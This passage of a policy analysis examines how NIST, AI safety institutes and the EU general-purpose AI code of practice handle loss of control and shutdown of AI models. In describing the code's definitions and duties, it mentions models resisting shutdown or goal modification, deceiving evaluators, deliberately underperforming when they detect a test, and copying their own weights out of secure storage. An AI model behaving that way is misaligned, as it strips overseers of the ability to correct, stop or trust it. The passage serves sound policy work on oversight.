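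The Center for AI Policy still wanted five changes. One was for NIST to recommend that companies decide what level of risk is unacceptable before measuring it. A company that measures first can set its limit just above the result. Another was a policy protecting employees who raise safety concerns in good faith from retaliation. The second draft therefore made one change and left out several others, and the one it made was the least likely to burden a company.

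NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) on documentation narrowed the scope to datasets and models, although the original topic had possibly included whole AI systems. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that the US digital rights group objected, arguing that many of the most significant risks arise from the way components interact. The group said it had found several research frameworks for documenting whole systems. It asked NIST to acknowledge the importance of system-level documentation and make clear that it would be a focus of future work.

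The July 2026 draft still leaves out systems. Amironesei and Dunietz write that practices for documenting systems are less mature and refer to a "dearth of literature" to build on. They leave the subject "to future work", which partly meets the request but doesn't commit NIST to doing that work. The exclusion matters for safety because a stop button is part of a system, and the draft defines a model as only its architecture and parameters. A company could therefore complete the model template without explaining how to switch the product off.

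The software industry's association, BSA (2025), asked instead for different tiers of documentation and better protection of proprietary information. The new draft advises companies to omit proprietary information from public documents, and notes that customers and regulators will often receive fuller ones. BSA seems to have got more of what it wanted than the digital rights group did, but some of this overlap may predate its comment, since the outline already concerned public-facing documents. The draft also advises companies to adapt the process to their size and capacity, which is close to another request from the digital rights group.

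### The 2026 work on AI agents

NIST's work on AI agents comes closer to the problem of shutdown. ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, asked in January 2026 how to secure agents. The request covered attacks such as prompt injection, but also models that cause harm without an attacker because they pursue the wrong objective. It is therefore broader than the European cybersecurity draft, which mostly deals with malicious third parties.

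In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) counted more than 80 substantive replies. The document numbers in the public file run past 500, so their selection probably left out several hundred submissions. Large companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft replied, as did university researchers and small projects. Only the App Association directly raised the effect on competition, warning that guidance written with the largest cloud companies in mind could shut out small developers.

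Many replies agreed that developers should not rely on a model to refuse harmful instructions. Perplexity and the Frontier Model Forum, among others, wanted at least one fixed layer of enforcement outside the model. In 2016, the IEEE's safety committee had instead recommended relying on incentives first, with external restrictions as a backup. A shutdown mechanism outside the model is easier to inspect than the model's reasons for cooperating, but it helps only if the agent can't access it or persuade a person not to use it.

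Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt that any one company can currently dominate the guidance, because the replies came from firms selling many different parts of an agent system. They worry more about what happens once NIST picks a design, such as one for checking an agent's identity. Courts might treat voluntary guidance as the measure of reasonable care, and government buyers or insurers might require it. Competitors would then have to build their products around the chosen design.

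NIST has since published principles on identity for AI agents. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that a concept paper of February 2026 drew more than 600 responses, which helped shape the ten principles published that October. Under the principles, an agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and the agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions. These principles resemble the invented clause under which a system cannot modify the components that shut it down. NIST plans to test the principles in demonstrations and pass what it learns to standards bodies. The large response gives NIST more evidence, but one person's email is probably easier to overlook among 600 than among 57.

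ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes later guidance, which sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced models. The practices cover agents that act without instruction in ways that undermine an operator's controls or human oversight. Developers should watch for unexpected activity, shut down undesired behaviour and confirm that they have contained an agent before it resumes work. In a standard, these practices would count as recommendations, the third of the five steps. They cover how people respond after an agent misbehaves, and do not require a company to build an agent that accepts correction.

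In March 2025 the Center for AI Policy asked for a separate document on misalignment and loss of control, and the practices cover part of that subject. NIST presents the practices as a response to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which is more likely to have prompted them than the group's comment.

Small organisations could contribute to this work in two ways, one much more open than the other. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that more than 400 people from industry, universities, civil society and elsewhere joined a workshop on AI incidents. Feedback on the ten practices came from a task group in NIST's AI consortium. NIST planned the group for organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents, so an independent researcher who doesn't work with one would have had little chance of joining. NIST also plans to form a broader community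 on AI incidents and use its discussions to inform future publications.

### Should government safety institutes write standards?

An institute that tests unreleased models learns things that most standards experts can't. Fort's *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that government AI safety institutes should use this knowledge to help develop international standards. They employ technical experts, already work with each other across borders and can bring together domestic companies and researchers. Fort also hopes they will represent the public interest in SC 42, where industry could gain too much influence because national bodies rely on domestic stakeholders for expertise.

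Fort proposes three arrangements, which could exist side by side:

| Arrangement | Main strength | Main weakness | Suitable subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes from 11 allied members, including the US, the UK and the EU | Speed and expertise | Other countries may not accept the result | Safety thresholds for advanced models |
| The US and China, possibly with US allies | Expertise and mutual trust | Political suspicion; industry and civil society mostly excluded | Incident response plans |
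| SC 42, with institutes as advisers or nominated experts | Broad international acceptance | Slow, with less AI expertise | Terminology and shared technical interfaces |

The allied institutes could also submit their standards to SC 42 later, much as NIST plans to do with its zero drafts. The third arrangement requires the least setup, because SC 42 already exists and a national body can nominate an institute's expert.

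The US institute was renamed CAISI, then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence after an executive order directed federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". It has done some of what Fort wanted. According to ExecutiveGov, the ten incident practices draw on the institute's own tests of advanced models and their safeguards. NIST also assigned the institute, as part of its initiative on agent standards, to support industry-led standards and US leadership in international bodies.

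So far, the institute's knowledge has mainly gone into voluntary US guidance. Under the division of work that NIST presented in March 2026, its Information Technology Laboratory handles technical standards, while the institute evaluates models and develops security practices. Both are part of NIST, so lessons from an incident could reach SC 42 through the project on incident reporting, which a NIST employee edits. This would resemble Fort's third arrangement, with the laboratory as the go-between, but there is no public evidence yet that it has happened.

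It is less certain that an institute will speak for the public. Fort wants its experts to disregard national interests in technical working groups. But NIST's presentation describes its standards work as partly a way to ensure US leadership and counter adversaries' growing influence, and the institute's duties include evaluating adversaries' AI systems for security weaknesses and foreign influence. Experts can still give sound technical advice under such a mandate, but other delegations have reason to check whose interests a proposal serves. The arrangement with China also looks harder to achieve than it did in 2024.

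The United Kingdom renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Fort had considered it a leader in AI safety but thought the government would have to redefine or expand its mandate before it could work on standards. The renaming did not do that, and BSI still represents the country in SC 42. The institute's findings would reach the committee only if BSI nominated a member of the institute's staff or another expert presented them.

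## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

According to Euronews (2025), the European Commission appointed thirteen independent experts to write a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, and about 1,000 participants could give feedback. The Commission chose the experts itself rather than waiting for national bodies to nominate them. Companies that sign the code must assess the risk of losing control of their most advanced models, including the risk that nobody can shut them down.

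### Why a code came before a standard

CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that Article 56 of the AI Act provides for a code of practice on general-purpose models. Time was probably the main reason for starting with a code. The duties for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a year before most of the high-risk rules were originally due. The experts finished the code in about nine months, whereas EN 18286 took more than three years from the Commission's first request to citation. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code as a possible "bridge" until harmonised standards for general-purpose AI exist.

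The code has a weaker legal effect than a harmonised standard. Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025), a law firm's guide, notes that following the code brings no presumption of conformity. However, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). A company that doesn't sign must show that its own methods satisfy the Act, which may take more time and work.

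Signatories may notice little practical difference between following the code and following a cited standard, as long as the Commission's AI Office accepts the code. But they depend on the office's judgement, while a provider that follows a cited standard is legally presumed to comply.

### Four rounds of comments

The AI Office selected the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs for expertise, diversity of gender and geography, and independence, which ruled out financial interests. They led four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on the most advanced models. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical measures against risk.

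| Stage | Date | What an outsider could do |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Closed in September 2024 | Submit written answers, as 427 respondents did |
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | Comment until 28 November, if registered |
| Second draft | December 2024 | Comment until 15 January 2025, if registered |
| Third draft | March 2025 | Comment until 30 March, if registered |
| Final code | 10 July 2025 | Sign it as a provider, or apply to test signatories' models |

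Anyone who wanted to comment on the drafts had to register with the code's plenary. More than 1,000 stakeholders expressed interest and the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 report by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) expected nearly 1,000 stakeholders at the first round of meetings, but it was probably counting people rather than organisations.

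A survey on the first draft drew 354 submissions. Participants had two weeks to reply, compared with at least 12 weeks in a European public enquiry. If the five-person firm from the earlier examples had spent two working days on each draft, it would have paid €2,880 in staff time, about a quarter of the cost of taking part in JTC 21 for a year. It would not have needed a national body's nomination to take part.

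Participants could also discuss the drafts openly. Ball and Brundage (2024) published their comments on the first draft as *On the EU AI Code of Practice* the day before the deadline. Brundage had been head of policy research at OpenAI, and Ball was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a US research institute. JTC 21's confidentiality rules would have barred them from publishing comments on one of its working drafts.

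Being heard in the meetings was harder. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that participants had to submit questions in advance through an online tool and vote on them, and that the AI Office normally considered only the ten most popular. During the meetings, participants could not type comments or unmute themselves. A researcher with an unusual concern therefore needed other participants' support, but when the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants, it did not get one. Its secretary general wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked people up afterwards.

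Some outsiders spoke to the working groups. Catelijne Muller of ALLAI, a Dutch responsible-AI organisation, presented its views to them several times. ALLAI concentrated on the safety and security part, but in its account it doesn't identify a sentence that changed as a result.

### Loss of control in each draft

The law firm Gilbert + Tobin summarised the first draft's definition of loss of control as an inability to control powerful autonomous models, while another firm, Perkins Coie, described models that nobody can contain. The second draft renamed the risk "loss of human oversight". The third draft went back to "loss of control", which is among four risks that developers had to assess, according to *EU AI Act*, comments from Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. The final text is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

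| Draft | Wording | Shutdown, deception or resistance |
|---|---|---|
| First | "inability to control powerful autonomous GPAI" (Gilbert + Tobin's summary) | None in either law firm's summary |
| Second | "inability to oversee and control powerful autonomous general-purpose AI" | Deception in the definition; resistance to goal modification in a separate list |
| Third | "loss of control" (as Hugging Face lists it) | Not covered in Hugging Face's list of the four risks |
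| Final | "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | All three in the definition |

The final definition is much closer to corrigibility than the second draft's. It refers to correcting a model and shutting it down, and lists deception, power-seeking and resistance to goal modification among the possible causes of losing control. It also drops the second draft's requirement that the loss of control threaten public safety or lead to another systemic risk.

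One change went the other way. The second draft included "resistance to goal modification" in a list of tendencies that providers had to consider, but the final list includes only "harmful" resistance. The drafters may have wanted to exclude good resistance, such as a model resisting a criminal's attempt to retrain it. But a company could also use the word to argue that its model's resistance was harmless. The definition of loss of control makes this argument harder, because it mentions resistance without the word "harmful".

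The code's treatment of deception became more precise. The second draft put "deceive" in quotation marks, while the final chapter has a glossary entry that covers a model detecting a test and deliberately underperforming. When signatories evaluate a model, they must use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk of such deception, which simple shutdown trials would not detect.

Other parts of the code lost detail. The second draft proposed performance indicators, such as the percentage of identified risks for which a company had defined an unacceptable level, with a target of 100%, but the final chapter has none. The number of commitments for the most advanced models fell from 19 in the second draft to 16 in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and 10 in the final version, partly because the drafters merged some of them. The Ada Lovelace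 Institute, a British research body, judged the third draft's safeguards considerably weaker than the first's.

It is hard to tell who added the reference to shutdown. The AI Standards Lab's catalogue covers some of the same subjects, but so does much other safety research, and several of the chairs were experts in the field themselves.

### What signatories must do about it

A signatory that has trained a model that can operate a computer, for example, must describe scenarios in which people lose control of the model. It must also test the model, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and define measurable risk tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Tiers are mandatory for loss of control, but for some other risks a signatory may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

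The company then decides, with a safety margin, whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company may not proceed with developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk. It must explain its decision to the AI Office in a report. If the model copies its own weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) out of secure storage, the company must report this within five days.

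The code is not a standard, but its commitments work much like requirements, so loss of control is on the fourth of the five steps. Testing is compulsory, and under the chapter other researchers should be able to reproduce the results. Loss of control doesn't reach the fifth step because the company chooses the test and the pass mark. If a model resisted shutdown in 4 of 200 trials, the company would have to decide whether 2% is too many and justify its answer.

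Corrigibility is on the second step. The code lists resistance to correction as a source of risk, but no commitment requires a company to build a model that accepts correction. A company could instead keep the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage, and argue that this makes the risk acceptable.

Legislators outside the EU have also addressed loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, cite California's Senate Bill 53 and the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which two US senators introduced. Like the EU code, both include duties for developers to assess and mitigate the threat.

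### The dispute over privileged access

Companies that develop general-purpose models had their own workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory found that 15 US companies made up nearly half of the reported invitation list. About 350 other organisations, including small firms, universities and civil society groups, could not attend. Sources told the Observatory that these organisations never received the minutes, despite a commitment to share them.

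Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the rights organisation Article 19 said participants learned there that only minor changes were still possible. Corporate Europe Observatory also objected to the three consulting firms that helped the AI Office run the process, because all of them had ties to model providers. A professor of public management told the group that such ties do not automatically create a conflict of interest but may be politically problematic.

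The best evidence of company influence concerns discrimination. The second draft required every provider of the most advanced models to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. In confidential papers, Google and Microsoft asked in identical words for this assessment to become optional, and the third draft made it optional. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argued against the change because fundamental rights are central to the Act's definition of systemic risk. 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to the Commission, criticized the draft for also making measures against child sexual abuse material voluntary.

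In the final chapter, companies looking for further risks must draw on a list of examples that includes both subjects, but they may conclude that neither is a systemic risk for their model. The identical wording suggests that Google and Microsoft coordinated their requests. The most natural explanation for the change is that these requests caused it, but the wording doesn't prove this.

Hugging Face, which was on the workshop list and had access to the chairs, argued that the four compulsory risks would shut smaller actors and researchers out of developing the technology, and that cyber offence was by far the most concrete of the four. Loss of control remained compulsory despite this criticism.

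The Commission did not reply to Corporate Europe Observatory before the report appeared. The chairs had written in the second draft that they wanted the process to be as transparent and accessible as possible. When it announced the third draft, the Commission had listed the workshops for providers and said that the chairs planned more for civil society and for companies that build on others' models. In July 2025, the chairs responsible for the safety chapter wrote that the chapter reflected feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts and had required "difficult trade-offs", but they did not address the accusation directly.

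Others complained that companies had too little influence. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, called the second draft too prescriptive and said that members of civil society led the working groups. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw the arrangement as a possible compromise, since the Act did not require the Commission to include civil society.

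It was reasonable to consult the companies that would have to apply the code, since they know which tests are feasible, but this does not justify withholding the minutes. The AI Office could have shared them after removing trade secrets. The concern persisted after the report. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, wrote in June that the Commission was giving a few leading US companies privileged access as drafting neared its end. That month, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl planned to complain to the European Ombudsman about conflicts of interest.

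### What small firms get

The chairs assumed that the safety chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 providers worldwide. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations). The chairs warned that hundreds of models could pass this threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it or find other ways to limit the rules to the most advanced models.

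A small firm that does develop such a model can provide less detail in its report to the AI Office and put one board member in charge of overseeing risk, where a large company would normally need a committee or an independent body. It can also ask the AI Office for help with external testing. But it still has to protect its model against threats such as a team of about ten professional hackers with a budget of up to €1 million, which a firm of five would struggle to do.

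Most small firms use somebody else's model, so they benefit from the code's transparency chapter, which includes a standard form for documenting models. The Society for Computers and Law's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* explains that this information helps companies integrate models into their products. Unlike most standards, the code is free to download.

The safety chapter also gives independent researchers a role after the drafting. Signatories must generally let qualified outside evaluators test a model before its release. After release, they must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. A company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. A researcher could use this access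 to run shutdown trials. However, the company chooses the evaluators and need not provide this access if the model is no riskier than one already assessed.

### Signatories and enforcement

In September 2026, the Commission's list included 21 companies that had signed the whole code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta was not on the list and, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, a web page about the drafting, refused to sign. Signatories have a task force, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently. Researchers who want to influence how companies interpret "loss of control" would probably have to persuade a member of the task force.

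The AI Office could not enforce the duties for their first year. Its enforcement powers began in August 2026 for new models and will extend in 2027 to models that were already on the market when the duties began. The code is still voluntary, but a company that hasn't signed must now be ready to defend its own methods to the AI Office.

Enforcement also depends on staff. The chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and recruit as actively as the UK's AI Security Institute. A company's risk tiers are hard to challenge without experts who understand the model, and the public normally sees only summaries of the reports.

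### Settled and unsettled questions

A formal standard could eventually replace parts of the code. Roberts and Ziosi argue in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* that traditional standards bodies should deal with well-established, or "trailing-edge", problems and leave "leading-edge" ones to faster organisations. Ziosi helped to run one alternative to those bodies as vice-chair of the code's working group on risk assessment.

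Researchers interviewed 50 experts about standards for fairness in large language models. ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop, and one interviewee estimated that newcomers need more than 18 months to feel comfortable taking part. By then, the method they came to propose may be out of date. Efforts to include more people can slow the work further, because new members reopen questions the others had nearly settled. Some leading AI companies, such as OpenAI, were largely absent from the committees.

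Roberts and Ziosi preferred a division of labour in which standards bodies write general rules on process and management, and industry consortia and government institutes supply detailed tests. They also considered replacing the traditional standards bodies, as happened with internet standards. But companies needed common internet standards to make their products work together, and they have less incentive to agree on rules that protect other people. Another option was to speed up the existing procedures, but these would still be slow compared with AI development, and the change could weaken scrutiny.

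The fairness case study doesn't fully apply to loss of control. Fairness is hard to standardise internationally partly because countries disagree about it. One interviewee said that a US rule of thumb for detecting discrimination would be illegal to apply in the UK. Few governments would object to a company being able to shut down its own model, but it is difficult to measure whether the company can.

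A formal standard would have two advantages over the code. It would carry a presumption of conformity, and its committee would have to deal with every enquiry comment, whereas the code's chairs could take what they found useful. However, the influence of large companies in JTC 21 could lead to a weaker text, and the presumption would then protect companies that did no more than that text required.

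A standard would also be harder to update. The chairs recommended reviewing the safety chapter about every two years, with emergency changes in exceptional cases, while a European standard may go five years without a review. A standard begun in autumn 2024, when the chairs started work, would appear in 2030 at the Commission's average of six years per standard.

A standard could therefore require companies to keep the shutdown mechanism out of the model's reach, record failed shutdowns and let outsiders repeat the tests, since these requirements don't depend on a particular theory of AI. The code could cover the tests and the acceptable failure rate, both of which researchers are likely to revise as models change.

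As of July 2025, the Commission had not requested a harmonised standard on general-purpose models. Pouget and colleagues explained that its original and updated requests covered only high-risk systems, and that requests on other parts of the Act might follow. The closest formal work is at ISO and IEC, where experts are drafting TS 42119-8 on testing language models and discussing a possible standard on AI safety. The code's safety chapter allows signatories to rely on international standards that cover its provisions, so this work could become useful in Europe before JTC 21 writes its own standards on the subject.
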